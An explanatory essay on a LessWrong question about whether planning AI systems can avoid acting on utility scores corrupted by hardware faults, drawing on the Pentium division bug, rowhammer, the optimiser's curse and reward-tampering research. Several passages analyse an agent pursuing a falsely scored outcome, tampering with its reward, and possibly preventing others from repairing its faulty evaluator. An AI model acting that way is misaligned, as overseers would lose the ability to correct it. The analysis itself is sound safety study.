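# Can a Planning or Optimising AI Avoid Depending on a Utility Function That Hardware Faults Can Corrupt?

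## The question and the terms it needs

Many artificial intelligence programs decide what to do by scoring possible plans and carrying out the one with the highest score. These programs run on physical computers, which occasionally get a calculation wrong. If an error gives a bad plan the highest score, the system will carry it out. Whether an AI system can plan without this vulnerability is a narrow question within AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it.

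The question comes from Chantiel, a pseudonymous contributor to LessWrong, an online forum for discussion of reasoning and AI. *All of Chantiel's Comments + Replies* includes posts there about infinite ethics, decision theory and ways of limiting an AI's impact on the world. In a discussion of hardware errors, Chantiel wrote, "I have yet to come across any optimization, planning algorithm, or AI architecture" that avoids the flaw of people giving the planning algorithm a utility function that a hardware bug could corrupt. Chantiel was not sure that an architecture without this flaw exists, and asked for counterexamples but offered no proof that there are none.

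### Utility functions, planners and evaluators

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for more wanted outcomes. For chess, a simple rule gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The example used from here on is slightly richer. A depot has to choose one of three routes for a van carrying 20 parcels, and its utility function is the number of parcels that arrive on time, divided by 20. On Route A, 18 parcels arrive on time, so it scores 0.9. On Route B, 10 arrive on time, for a score of 0.5, and on Route C, 2 do, for a score of 0.1.

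The planner is the part of the system that searches for a plan, by any method. With three routes, it can check each one and keep the best. With billions, it needs a more efficient method, such as A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard algorithm that explores the most promising partial routes first. The evaluator is the program that computes the score of a plan or an outcome. In the depot, it is a few lines of code, running on a physical chip, that count the on-time parcels and do the division.

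Chantiel assumes that we can write down what people want as a rule and that the code implements this rule correctly. Writing the rule is easy for chess and parcels but very hard for most things that matter. The remaining problem is that the hardware may not run correct code correctly. This could affect more than utility functions. Chantiel pointed out that if a system computes how likely its models of the world are to be true, a hardware error could return a probability of 1 for a false model.

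The first person to reply mistook Chantiel's problem for wireheading. Reinforcement learning trains a system by sending it a reward signal, and *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses "wireheading" for the system's incentive to shortcut the sensor that delivers the reward. The paper's remedy is to have the system treat the reward signal as evidence from which to learn a utility function, and to constrain its actions so that the incentive to wirehead is removed. In Chantiel's scenario, a hardware fault occurs while the evaluator is processing the description of an outcome, and the evaluator outputs a wrong number. There is no reward sensor, the system never tampers with its utility function, and nobody changes its code. The fault can occur while the machine is still comparing plans, before it has acted, so a constraint on actions does not obviously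 help.

### Specification, implementation and what the planner receives

The discussion soon became confused. One commenter blamed the phrase "the utility function", which people were by then using for three different things, and gave each a letter.

S is the specification, the utility function as its designers define it. In the depot, S is the formula "on-time parcels divided by 20". It gives Route C a score of 0.1, and no event inside any computer can alter that. (The commenter defined S as the function specified in the software, where Chantiel spoke of a mathematical specification. If the code has no bugs, the two coincide.)

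H is the implementation, the function that the machine actually computes, including the effects of any hardware faults. Without a fault, the depot's computer returns 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and H agrees with S. If a fault makes it return 7 for Route C, H and S differ only on Route C. Strictly speaking, H may not be a function of the route, since the output can also depend on the state of the hardware at that moment.

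R is the passed representation, whatever description of the utility function the planner receives as data. It could take several forms:

- the formula itself, in symbols, from which a planner could infer that more punctual parcels always mean a higher score, without scoring a single route;
- a way of calling the evaluator, so that the planner submits a route and gets a number back;
- a description of the depot's computer, circuits and faults and all, from which a planner could work out what the machine would output for any route.

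The commenter used these letters to object that Chantiel's imagined system sets R equal to H, which is already a design fault because the designers want S maximised. Chantiel agreed but replied that every planner seems to have this fault. Chantiel wrote that in practice, a programmer who wants a low-cost plan writes one line that calls A* with a cost function (a utility function reversed so that lower is better) and a set of options to search.

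Chantiel and the commenter probably meant different things by R. Chantiel's one-line program passes a way to call the evaluator, which returns H's numbers, including the wrong ones, but no information about why they are wrong. The commenter's "R = H" meant passing data about the hardware itself. A planner with a description of the circuits could search for faults deliberately, whereas one that can only submit routes would find them only by chance. Much of the later disagreement depends on how much this difference matters.

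### Kinds of hardware fault

The fault that matters here is silent data corruption, a hardware error that changes a result without any crash or warning. If the depot's computer crashes, the van gets no route and somebody notices. Silent errors differ in what happens when someone runs the same calculation again, and most of the proposed remedies depend on that difference.

A transient fault happens once. For example, a stray particle might strike a memory cell and turn a stored 0 into a 1. The computer might give Route C a score of 7 at nine o'clock and 0.1 when it repeats the calculation a minute later.

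A persistent defect is a lasting flaw in one particular chip. For example, a tiny flaw in its multiplying circuit might make only certain products wrong. A computer with that chip will give Route C the wrong score today and probably tomorrow, while another computer of the same model scores it correctly.

An input-triggered fault is a mistake in the design, so a given input produces the same wrong result on every machine of that design. The best-known case is the division bug in Intel's Pentium processor, which became public in 1994. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, was summing the reciprocals of certain prime numbers on several computers when he found inconsistencies in his Pentium's results. He spent months ruling out his own code and other parts of the machine before concluding that the processor was at fault.

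The Pentium divided much as a schoolchild does long division, one digit of the answer at a time. At each step it looked up the next digit in a table built into the chip, and the digit could be anything from −2 to 2. A few entries that should have held a 2 were missing from the table, and the chip read them as 0. Most divisions never touched those entries. When one did, the chip wrote down a digit that was too small, and the steps that followed could not make up the difference. The standard demonstration divides 4,195,835 by 3,145,727:

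| | Quotient |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1.333820449 |
| Flawed Pentium | 1.333739069 |

Every affected Pentium gave the same wrong answer every time, so repeating the division on the same chip, or on another from the same batch, did not reveal the error. Running it on a processor with a different divider revealed the error at once. Although the error was perfectly repeatable, it was only about 0.006 per cent, so a planner that relied on this quotient would choose wrongly only between plans that were nearly tied.

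Chantiel's own example was rowhammer, which does not fit neatly under any of these headings. When a program reads the same rows of a memory chip repeatedly at high speed, the electrical disturbance can flip bits in a neighbouring row, and attackers can use these flips to take control of a machine. The first comprehensive study of the effect appeared in 2014. Rowhammer looks input-triggered because the pattern of memory accesses sets it off, but which bits flip depends on the weak cells of the individual chip. Chantiel allowed for this by saying that another copy of the evaluator would return the same wrong score if its hardware had the same vulnerability.

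### What one bit can do to a score

The effect of a flipped bit on a score depends heavily on which bit flips. Computers commonly store a number such as 0.5 in a 32-bit floating-point format, which resembles scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, eight bits hold the exponent (which sets the scale of the number) and 23 bits hold the fraction (which sets its exact digits). Suppose Route B's score is correctly stored as 0.5, and exactly one of its bits flips before the planner compares the routes.

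| Bit that flips | Route B's score becomes | Route the planner picks |
|---|---|---|
| Sign bit | −0.5 | A |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | B |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 | B |
| Any of the other six exponent bits | 0.125 or less | A |
| Any of the 23 fraction bits | between 0.5 and 0.75 | A |

Only two of the 32 possible flips in Route B's score change the choice. Both raise the score above Route A's 0.9, and for this planner a score of 1.0 does as much damage as one with 38 zeros. Two of the 32 possible flips in Route C's score are also enough to make the planner choose it, even though it is the worst route. Seven of the 32 possible flips in Route A's score lower it below 0.5, and the van then takes Route B. That is worse for the depot than Route A, but much better than Route C.

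The absurdly large number matters more when the planner faces uncertainty. Such a planner usually multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. An outcome with a false score of 1.7 × 10³⁸ would then outweigh every correct score, even if its probability were one in a billion billion billion. Chantiel's hypothetical AI maximises expected utility in this way, so both the size and the direction of an error can affect its choices.

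A wrong sign in Route B's score is fairly harmless, but one in a number that multiplies every score does much more. Suppose the depot's code multiplies each score by a stored weight of 1, and the weight's sign bit flips. The routes now score −0.9, −0.5 and −0.1, so the planner reliably picks Route C, which has the highest score but is the worst plan. This is a sign flip in the full sense, an error that reverses the whole ranking.

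### What would count as avoiding the problem

"Avoid" in the original question can mean at least three things, and the answer need not be the same for all of them.

On the strictest reading, the system computes no utility function when it decides. The depot might give the driver a card that reads "Route B on market days, otherwise Route A". The driver follows the card without scoring the routes, so there is no score to get wrong that morning. But somebody presumably compared the routes when writing the card, and a fault then could have corrupted the instructions.

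On a looser reading, the system may compute a utility function as long as its search does not steer towards the faults. The planner might still get a wrong score by accident, as any program might compute a wrong number, but searching harder would make this more likely only because it involves more calculations.

On the third reading, faults can still occur but must do little harm. The depot could score each route twice and compare the results, or reject any score above 1, since no route can deliver more than 20 parcels out of 20. The limit of 1 would catch the 1.7 × 10³⁸ in the table but miss the 1.0.

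As worded, Chantiel's request is for the strictest of these, an architecture in which no vulnerable utility function goes into a planner. The commenter who had introduced S, H and R answered "Yes you have", because ordinary optimisation procedures do not analyse the hardware to exploit it. That is a claim about steering, so both could be right. The third reading may be the one that matters to someone who has to run such a system. If a depot never sends out the van on Route C, its manager has little reason to care whether the computer once briefly scored that route at 7.

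## The view that every planner inherits its evaluator's faults

Chantiel suspects that no planner escapes the problem, because a planner looks for the plan with the highest score. If a hardware fault gives a bad plan an enormous score, a planner that is better at finding high scores is more likely to find that plan.

### The loop that keeps the best plan

Chantiel illustrated the argument with one of the simplest possible planners. For each plan in turn, it predicts the outcome and gets a score from the evaluator. It keeps whichever plan has the highest score so far and outputs that plan when the list runs out. For simplicity, Chantiel assumed that the system can predict every outcome exactly and that the computer is fast enough to check every plan.

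Suppose correct scores lie between 0 and 1, but the description of one outcome triggers a fault that makes the evaluator return 999,999,999. In the depot example, that outcome is Route C, and there is also a new Route D, on which all 20 parcels arrive on time.

| Route | Correct score (S) | Score the machine returns (H) | Best route so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | A |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
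| C | 0.1 | 999,999,999 | C |
| D | 1.0 | 1.0 | C |

Route D is a perfect delivery, but it cannot displace Route C because no correct score is higher than 1. Reordering the routes would not help.

Chantiel first described this as the AI "hacking" its utility function, but later regretted the phrase because readers took it to mean that the AI edits its code. The code doesn't change. H already had a very high value at Route C before the planner started, so an agent that faithfully maximises H will send the van on Route C. Chantiel called this an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. H agrees with S on nearly every plan, but the planner selects the one plan where they disagree.

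Errors that make a plan's score too low usually matter less. If a fault gave Route D a score of −999,999,999 and Route C were scored correctly, the planner would take Route A and deliver 18 parcels on time instead of 20. A long list of plans usually contains another plan almost as good as the best one, so losing the best plan does little harm.

The damage from a transient fault also depends on whether the program stores the best plan's score or recalculates it. Chantiel's loop recalculates it at every comparison. If the fault on Route C happens only once, Route C's score is back to 0.1 by the next comparison, and Route D replaces it. The planner can still end up with a worse plan. If it checks A, then C, then B, it discards A because of the fault and ends up with B. A program that stores the best score to save time would keep the false score until the end, so a microsecond error can decide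 a search that takes days. Recalculating on the same machine makes no difference if the fault is input-triggered.

Chantiel doubted that a more sophisticated planner would do better. If all we know about a planner is that it takes a utility function and a set of options and returns the highest-scoring option it can find, we should not be surprised when it returns the plan with the false score. A separate dispute is whether a planner that never sees the hardware could find such a plan except by luck.

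### Choosing a safer function

Chantiel argued that even if the planner were given a safer function than H, something would have to choose that function, and that this choice is itself an optimisation problem.

Suppose the depot's computer has to choose between three candidates: the original formula, the same formula with a limit of 1, and a version that does the calculation twice. It predicts the deliveries that would follow from using each candidate, scores them with H, the only utility function it has for this, and keeps the candidate with the highest score. If the predicted deliveries under the original formula happen to trigger the fault, that formula scores 999,999,999 and the computer keeps it. The computer could first choose a safer function for scoring the candidates, but it would have to make that choice using another function that a fault could corrupt, and so on.

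Because of this regress, an agent cannot reach certainty by checking itself with its own evaluator, but it may still gain something by trying. Choosing between three candidate functions might take three evaluations, while planning a complicated task might take billions. If every evaluation is equally likely to go wrong, the choice of function is much less likely to fail than the later planning. The designers could also choose the function themselves before switching the system on, although the function would still have to run on a chip. The regress therefore supports Chantiel's strict claim that there is always a vulnerable function somewhere more than the practical worry that the vulnerability will do harm.

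### How the number of evaluations matters

How likely the planner is to choose a corrupted plan depends on how many evaluations it makes. Let p be the chance that one evaluation returns a spuriously huge score, high enough to beat every correct score. The chance that this evaluation escapes is 1 − p. If the faults are independent, the chance that all N evaluations escape is (1 − p)^N. The chance that a corrupted plan wins is therefore:

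1 − (1 − p)^N

Take p to be one in a trillion, or 10⁻¹², and suppose that the machine scores a million plans per second.

| Evaluations (N) | Running time | Chance that a corrupted plan wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1 second | 0.0001% |
| 10⁹ | 17 minutes | 0.1% |
| 10¹¹ | 28 hours | 9.5% |
| 10¹² | 12 days | 63% |
| 10¹³ | 116 days | 99.995% |

The value of p here is only illustrative. As long as the chance is small, it is roughly p times N, so ten times as many evaluations carry about ten times the risk. At N = 1/p, the chance reaches about 63 per cent.

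This is why Chantiel thought that hardware faults are more dangerous for a planner than for most other programs. One commenter had argued that they are a negligible part of the danger from AI, attributing at least 80 per cent of the probability of failure to people not working out how to design an AI with the right goals, and most of the rest to people failing to code or train a correct design. Chantiel agreed that an arbitrary complex program is much more likely to fail for some other reason. But if a program that draws a picture gets one number in a trillion wrong, the result is probably one odd-looking dot. A planner keeps only the highest number, which may be the one that is wrong.

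The value of p includes only hardware errors that produce a huge score, so it differs from the overall error rate. Only one of the 32 possible single-bit flips in a stored score of 0.5 has this effect. Dividing the error rate by 32 would still not give p, because an evaluation usually involves many other stored numbers, and an error in any of them could affect the result.

The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose that one machine in a thousand has a persistent defect that corrupts one evaluation in a billion, and the other machines are perfect. The average rate is still one in a trillion. But if a single machine, picked at random, runs all trillion evaluations, the chance of a corrupted winner is only about 0.1 per cent, because the machine probably has no defect. If 10,000 machines share the work, the chance rises to about 61 per cent. The simple formula is therefore nearly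 right for a large search spread over many machines, but may be far off for a search on one machine.

N also counts evaluations, and a more capable planner may need fewer of them. A* can often find the best route without scoring most of the alternatives. A planner that finds an equally good plan with a thousandth of the evaluations has roughly a thousandth of the risk, if faults strike at random. Chantiel's worry that more powerful planners are more exposed holds only if they evaluate more plans or if their search leads them towards the faults.

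### The optimiser's curse

Selecting the highest score favours options whose scores are too high, even on perfect hardware. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than that estimate, even if none of the individual estimates is biased.

The simplest example in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* has three options, each worth exactly zero. The estimates contain random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the typical size of an error) of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who picks it expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options, 1.54 with ten, and around 2 with 30.

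*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the chosen option's overestimate, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is zero or more on average. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, or the decision-maker would not have chosen it, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option's overestimate is zero on average, because which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates.

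Disappointment does not always mean that the decision was bad. It is largest when all three options are worth the same, in which case no other choice would have been better. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. When they are three standard deviations apart, those figures are 98 per cent and 0.07. The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of a simulation error that had made the original figures, 0.22 and 0.00, too low.

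A hardware fault of the sort Chantiel described is much worse than this because the error is so large. When errors follow a bell curve, the disappointment grows very slowly with the number of plans compared. Even the highest of a trillion such estimates is only about seven standard deviations too high. If the depot's scores were typically wrong by 0.01, the winner of a trillion would be overrated by at most about 0.07. The planner might confuse plans that are nearly tied, but it would not choose a plan worth 0.1 over one worth 0.9. It would choose the worse plan if just one of the trillion evaluations went wrong and gave that plan a score of 999,999,999.

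Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates sceptically, by combining each one with what the decision-maker believed beforehand. This method is Bayesian, which means it uses the rules of probability to update earlier beliefs with new evidence. It could help with some hardware faults, much as the depot's limit of 1 would, because a score of 999,999,999 is much better evidence of a fault than of a very good route.

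But the adjustment requires probabilities, and Ben-Haim asks where the decision-maker is supposed to get them. The upper limit on how good a plan could be is obvious in the depot, but less clear for most goals. A computer also has to carry out the adjustment. The planner then maximises the adjusted score, and a fault after the adjustment can still make that score enormous.

Some AI safety researchers draw a broader conclusion from the optimiser's curse and argue against any design in which one part of an AI proposes plans solely to get a high grade from another part. If the proposing part is capable enough and can choose from a very wide range of plans, it will find plans that the grader scores too highly. This applies even if the grader is a purely mathematical function with no hardware. The depot's formula, for example, would give full marks to a plan that delivers every parcel on time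 to the wrong house. That is an error in S itself, not a difference between S and H. With either kind of error, choosing the top-scoring plan from a larger set makes it more likely that its score is badly wrong.

The same researchers accept that the curse is often mild. Someone choosing between three projects for next month may choose badly because of a passing mood, but is unlikely to choose a disaster, since none of the three was one. Similarly, when a transient hardware fault determines which plan wins, the choice is effectively random among the plans the planner was scoring. A depot that scores only sensible routes will still get a sensible route, though perhaps not the best one. The researchers prefer an AI that does not treat a grade as its goal, which raises the separate question of whether such an AI needs a utility function.

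### Would the agent repair its own evaluator?

The main objection to Chantiel came from the commenter who initially thought the problem was wireheading. The commenter argued that an AI with a faulty evaluator has a reason to fix it, and that this reason comes from the faulty evaluator itself.

The commenter asked Chantiel which of two possible worlds the AI would prefer, meaning which it would score higher. In world X, the AI keeps using the faulty evaluator, which returns 999,999,999 for W, the outcome that triggers the fault. In world Y, the AI uses a sound evaluator, which scores W correctly.

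Chantiel's first answer was X. If the AI switched to a sound evaluator, it would stop pursuing W and so, according to its current evaluator, give up a score of almost a billion. Chantiel also appealed to the common view that AIs would tend to protect their utility functions from change.

The commenter replied that the faulty evaluator is wrong only about W. It scores X and Y correctly, because neither triggers the fault. By the designers' standards, a world in which a broken chip makes the AI pursue an arbitrary outcome is worse than one in which the chip works, so even the faulty evaluator should give Y the higher score. In the depot, the equivalent would be having the faulty computer compare "keep this computer" with "replace it". If only 10 per cent of parcels would arrive on time with the current computer and 90 per cent with a new one, the faulty computer will recommend the replacement.

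Chantiel accepted this, but only for an AI that has not yet found W. Once the planner has scored W at 999,999,999, repairing the evaluator looks like a poor alternative. The outcome therefore depends on whether the AI notices the risk of hardware faults before it finds W. A more capable AI would probably notice the risk sooner, but it might also find W sooner. Chantiel thought that a person would think of the general risk long before finding a specific input that triggers a fault, but that an AI might be much better at narrow technical searches than at general reflection. The AI might also score a huge number of plans before taking its first action, which would leave it no time to repair the evaluator.

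The evaluator might give a low score to "my planner comes across W and pursues it", but this can help only if the evaluator is given that statement to score. An ordinary planner scores the plans it is considering and does not check whether the search itself is becoming dangerous. Chantiel suggested that a planner could make this check periodically, but had never heard of one that did.

The comparison of X and Y also depends on how much detail the evaluator receives. If the description of X is short, such as "the AI keeps its faulty evaluator", the evaluator may well score it correctly. But if the system predicts in full what would happen in X, the prediction includes the AI pursuing W and may contain the description that triggers the fault. The evaluator would then return 999,999,999 for X, and Chantiel's first answer would be right after all. The commenter's argument works for an AI that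 can think about its own faults in general terms without working through an example that triggers them.

The commenter also thought that Chantiel had exaggerated the danger, because a natural hardware fault would most likely crash the system or break something unimportant. The commenter added that an AI that survived the fault would still have a reason to make repairs, and that it might take measures such as adding extra checks and redundant hardware if its designers had not already done so.

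How soon the AI must improve its hardware depends on the kind of fault. At a million evaluations per second and p = 10⁻¹², an AI that improves its hardware after an hour has run a risk of about 0.4 per cent. If the improvement makes p a thousand times smaller, a later search of a trillion evaluations has a risk of about 0.1 per cent instead of 63 per cent. The AI could therefore be quite slow to act against random faults and still avoid most of the danger. Chantiel's rejoinder is much stronger if some input reliably triggers a fault and the planner is good at finding such inputs, because the AI might then find W in the first minute.

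### What the theory of goal preservation assumes

Both sides of this exchange relied on the idea that an agent will protect its goals. In Steve Omohundro's influential 2008 version of the argument, an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self is still working towards it, so a sufficiently intelligent system would tend to avoid changing its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) summarises this argument and puts it into mathematical form.

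In their model of goal changes, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will use at the next step. It makes this choice at every step. They deliberately make self-modification too easy by assuming that the agent can make any such change at any time. One of their examples is a chess-playing agent that enters its moves through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent enter, instead of a move, a command that can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

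Whether the agent enters the command depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future. If it uses the one it would have after the change, the command looks perfect, because every future scores 1. If it uses its current function, which rewards winning at chess, the command looks bad, because afterwards the agent would have no reason to play well. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function.

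The theorem assumes that the agent calculates its scores correctly and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, so it does not clearly support the commenter. In the model, the utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less, so the total has a fixed upper limit. If each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, the total cannot exceed 10. A score of 999,999,999 is therefore impossible in the model, although a faulty chip could easily produce it.

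The paper treats hardware damage only as a consequence of the agent's actions. For instance, a Mars rover might drive into a rock and damage its computer. A rover that anticipates this can avoid the rock, but it has no comparable way to avoid a fault that happens while it is still working out where to drive.

Under the theorem, an agent that maximises S will protect S, and repairing a faulty evaluator would be one way to do that. If the fault is input-triggered, H can also be treated as a utility function, one that ranks Route C first (the false score could be scaled down to 1 and the others kept below it). By the same reasoning, an agent that judges every future by H would want its future self to keep choosing Route C. It would have no reason to repair the fault and might have a reason to prevent others from doing so. If the fault is transient, H can't be treated this way, because the same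 plan can get different scores at different times and there is no fixed function to protect.

Chantiel asked during the discussion whether it is wrong to say that AIs tend to preserve their utility functions, if an AI would want to fix its evaluator. The answer depends on which function the speaker means, because repairing the evaluator changes H but preserves S.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reward function the designers intended from the one they implemented, which is typically a program running on a nearby computer. An agent tampers with the reward function if it makes the implemented function differ from the intended one, for example by changing the program's source code. It can also tamper with the input by interfering with the information the reward function receives about the world.

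According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has a reason to do these things when it can do them and doing them would increase the reward it observes. They draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, and look for a path from one of the agent's decisions, through the tampering, to a reward. If no such path exists, the agent has no reason to tamper. One way to remove the reason is to have the agent judge every future by its current reward function, including futures in which that function has changed. Everitt and colleagues credit several authors with discussing this method earlier, including Daniel Dewey in 2011.

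One of their examples looks a lot like Chantiel's problem. Some versions of the video game *Super Mario* have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent might use it to set its own score. The agent has to make those moves in the game, so the diagrams show them as decisions, with arrows leading to the altered score. But Chantiel's fault happens earlier, while the planner is still comparing moves. The diagrams have no arrow for an error in the calculation that produces the decision, because they represent an agent that is assumed to calculate correctly.

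Everitt and colleagues say that their design principles prevent reward tampering however capable the agent becomes. The principles could do this without reducing the risk that Chantiel described. An agent that has no reason to tamper but scores a trillion plans with p = 10⁻¹² still has a 63 per cent chance of choosing one with a corrupted score.

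## The view that a planner cannot find faults it is not shown

That 63 per cent is the chance that a random fault strikes one of the trillion plans the planner scores. Chantiel had a worse fear, that a powerful planner would home in on the faults. The commenter who introduced S, H and R thought that no ordinary planner could do this, and the discussion ends with that reply.

The reply points out that a planner such as A* receives only scores, never a description of the circuits that compute them. People who design planners usually assume that similar plans get similar scores, and they always assume that the score depends only on the plan. A hardware fault breaks the second assumption, because the score then also depends on the machine's history, such as what it computed a moment ago or whether a particle has just struck it. The planner searches through plans, not machine histories, so it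 can't work out which histories cause a fault. According to the commenter, the only way to get a planner that searches for hardware faults is to build one deliberately, by giving the hardware design to a sufficiently powerful planner.

The commenter also thought that the conditions for a fault were extremely unlikely in practice, so an ordinary planner would not find one by chance either. Whether each claim holds depends on the kind of fault.

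### Which faults depend on the plan

The machine scores a plan as h(x, z), where x is the plan and z is the state of the hardware at that moment, including anything left over from its past. The planner chooses x but does not directly control z.

With a transient fault such as a particle strike, z varies independently of x, so every plan has about the same small chance of a false score. The commenter is right that the planner cannot steer towards such a fault, except by choosing plans that take longer to score, which gives particles more time to strike. The planner may still encounter one by accident, with the probability 1 − (1 − p)^N from the previous section.

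When the input triggers the fault, z makes no difference, so h(x, z) is just H(x), an ordinary function of the plan. The commenter's premise is false in this case because the plans with false scores are inside the search space. The planner can return the highest-scoring one without knowing anything about circuits, provided its search can reach it.

A persistent defect has the same effect on the one machine that has it. If a thousand machines share the work, a plan gets a false score only when the defective machine scores it.

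Rowhammer complicates the argument for both sides. Whether a bit flips depends on the history of memory reads, but the planner's earlier requests help determine which rows the program reads. Even without information about the memory chip, a search that scores thousands of slight variations on one plan could in principle produce the reads that trigger the fault. However, the search would get no reward for coming close until a bit flipped and raised a score.

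### A trillion blind trials

Whether a planner finds an input-triggered fault depends a lot on how many inputs trigger it. A planner that tries plans at random, and learns nothing from their scores, could make 10¹² trials in 12 days at a million per second.

Suppose that the fault occurs only when 64 particular bits in the plan's description match one exact pattern. A random plan matches with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁴, or about one in 18 billion billion. The chance of at least one match in the whole search is approximately:

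10¹² × 2⁻⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸

That is about one in 18 million. The planner would have to run for about 400,000 years to have an even chance of finding the fault, so the commenter is right in practice. But this depends heavily on how specific the trigger is. If only 40 bits had to match, the same 12-day search would have a 60 per cent chance of success.

The Pentium bug was a real input-triggered fault, and a much more common one. Gwennap's December 1994 article *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* gives Intel's estimate that about one in nine billion random divisions (1.14 × 10⁻¹⁰) goes wrong. If scoring each plan takes one random division, a trillion plans would produce about 110 wrong results. Gwennap reports that the estimate agrees with more than a trillion of Intel's test cases.

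Of those 110 errors, only about a dozen would affect the fourth or fifth significant digit, and more than 80 per cent would lie beyond the sixth. The errors would also usually make scores too low, which is the harmless direction. Pratt (2005) worked out in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* that the chip behaves as if it were dividing a slightly smaller number, which would lower a score that comes straight from a division. At worst, the planner would pass over the best plan for one about 0.006 per cent worse.

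But small errors can grow in later steps. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and then multiplying by 3,145,727 should give back the original number, but a flawed Pentium gives 4,195,579. If an evaluator subtracts this result from the original number, it gets 256 instead of 0. On the depot's scale, a score of 256 would easily be the highest.

The rate of one in nine billion is also based on dividing random numbers, which few programs do. Tim Coe, a chip designer cited by Gwennap, found that divisions by numbers very slightly below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 are much more likely to fail. IBM, which suspended sales of Pentium computers over the bug, put the overall rate at one in 100 million, which Gwennap considers an extreme upper limit. Pratt got a far higher rate by dividing whole numbers below 100 after subtracting a millionth from each. But in the depot the divisor is always 20, which never triggers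 the bug.

| What the evaluator divides | Rate of wrong results | Wrong results in 10¹² divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of parcels by 20 | None | 0 |
| Random numbers (Intel's estimate) | 1 in 9 billion | About 110 |
| Typical numbers (IBM's estimate) | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 |
| By numbers just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 | 1 in 200,000 | 5 million |
| Small whole numbers less a millionth | 1 in 400 | 2.5 billion |

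The last row counts only errors of at least one part in a million. The same flawed chip could therefore be safe for one planner and give billions of wrong results for another, depending on the evaluator's code and the plans it scores.

The Pentium bug also casts doubt on the commenter's claim that people find such faults only by analysing the hardware. Thomas Nicely wasn't looking for a fault when he ran into it. The bug came from missing entries in a table. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an analysis of the chip's circuits, counts 16 missing entries, five of them harmful. Pratt points out that engineers who believe a program can never reach certain entries will not write tests to reach them. Random tests have a better chance of reaching them because they don't depend on the engineers' beliefs.

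### Why a rare fault gives a search nothing to follow

Practical planners usually use the scores they already have to decide which plan to try next, rather than trying plans at random. One of the simplest methods, hill-climbing, makes a small change to the best plan so far and keeps the change if the score goes up. This works when a partly right plan scores better than a completely wrong one.

If every correct bit of the 64-bit trigger raises the score a little, a hill-climber can flip the bits one at a time, keep the flips that help, and find the whole pattern in at most 64 flips. But if the score changes only when all 64 bits are correct, a plan with 63 correct bits scores no higher than a plan with none. The hill-climber then gets no sign that it is close, and has to guess among 2⁶⁴ patterns.

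The gradient of a function is the direction in which it rises fastest, together with how steeply it rises. Many planners and nearly all methods of training neural networks follow a gradient. A rare fault is like a very tall, thin pole in a field. Someone who walks uphill will never find it, because the ground does not slope towards it. The ordinary scores slope towards plans that are actually good, and there is usually no reason for the fault to be near those plans.

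This protection is weaker when faults cluster. The divisors that trigger the Pentium bug lie in five narrow bands, so a search that lands in one and keeps making small changes is likely to hit the bug again. If an error raised a score, the search could look nearby for a larger error.

### Circuits that used effects nobody had described

Some experiments have tested, more or less by accident, whether a search can exploit a physical feature that nobody has described to it. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex presented an electronic circuit that he had designed by artificial evolution, a search that repeatedly copies the better candidates with random changes. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, with 1,800 bits to specify the wiring (Thompson, 1997, *An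 Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1 kilohertz from one of 10 kilohertz by outputting a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. This was difficult because the circuit had no clock, and one cycle of a tone lasts roughly 100,000 times longer than a cell takes to react. The search started with 50 random strings of bits. For each string, a computer configured the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and based the score on the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. After two or three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

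Thompson then froze the cells to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no connected path to the output. Freezing one of these still seriously damaged the circuit's performance. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The search had no description of either effect. Like the commenter's planner, it had only strings of bits and their scores.

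The search exploited a physical effect, not a hardware fault. The chip worked normally and the score was correct. The experiment also somewhat supports the point about gradients. In earlier attempts, Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and those attempts failed. The search succeeded when the score rewarded very small improvements.

The circuit was less fragile than some later accounts suggest. Thompson found that it performed perfectly across the ten-degree range to which he had exposed the circuits during the search, whereas Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance.

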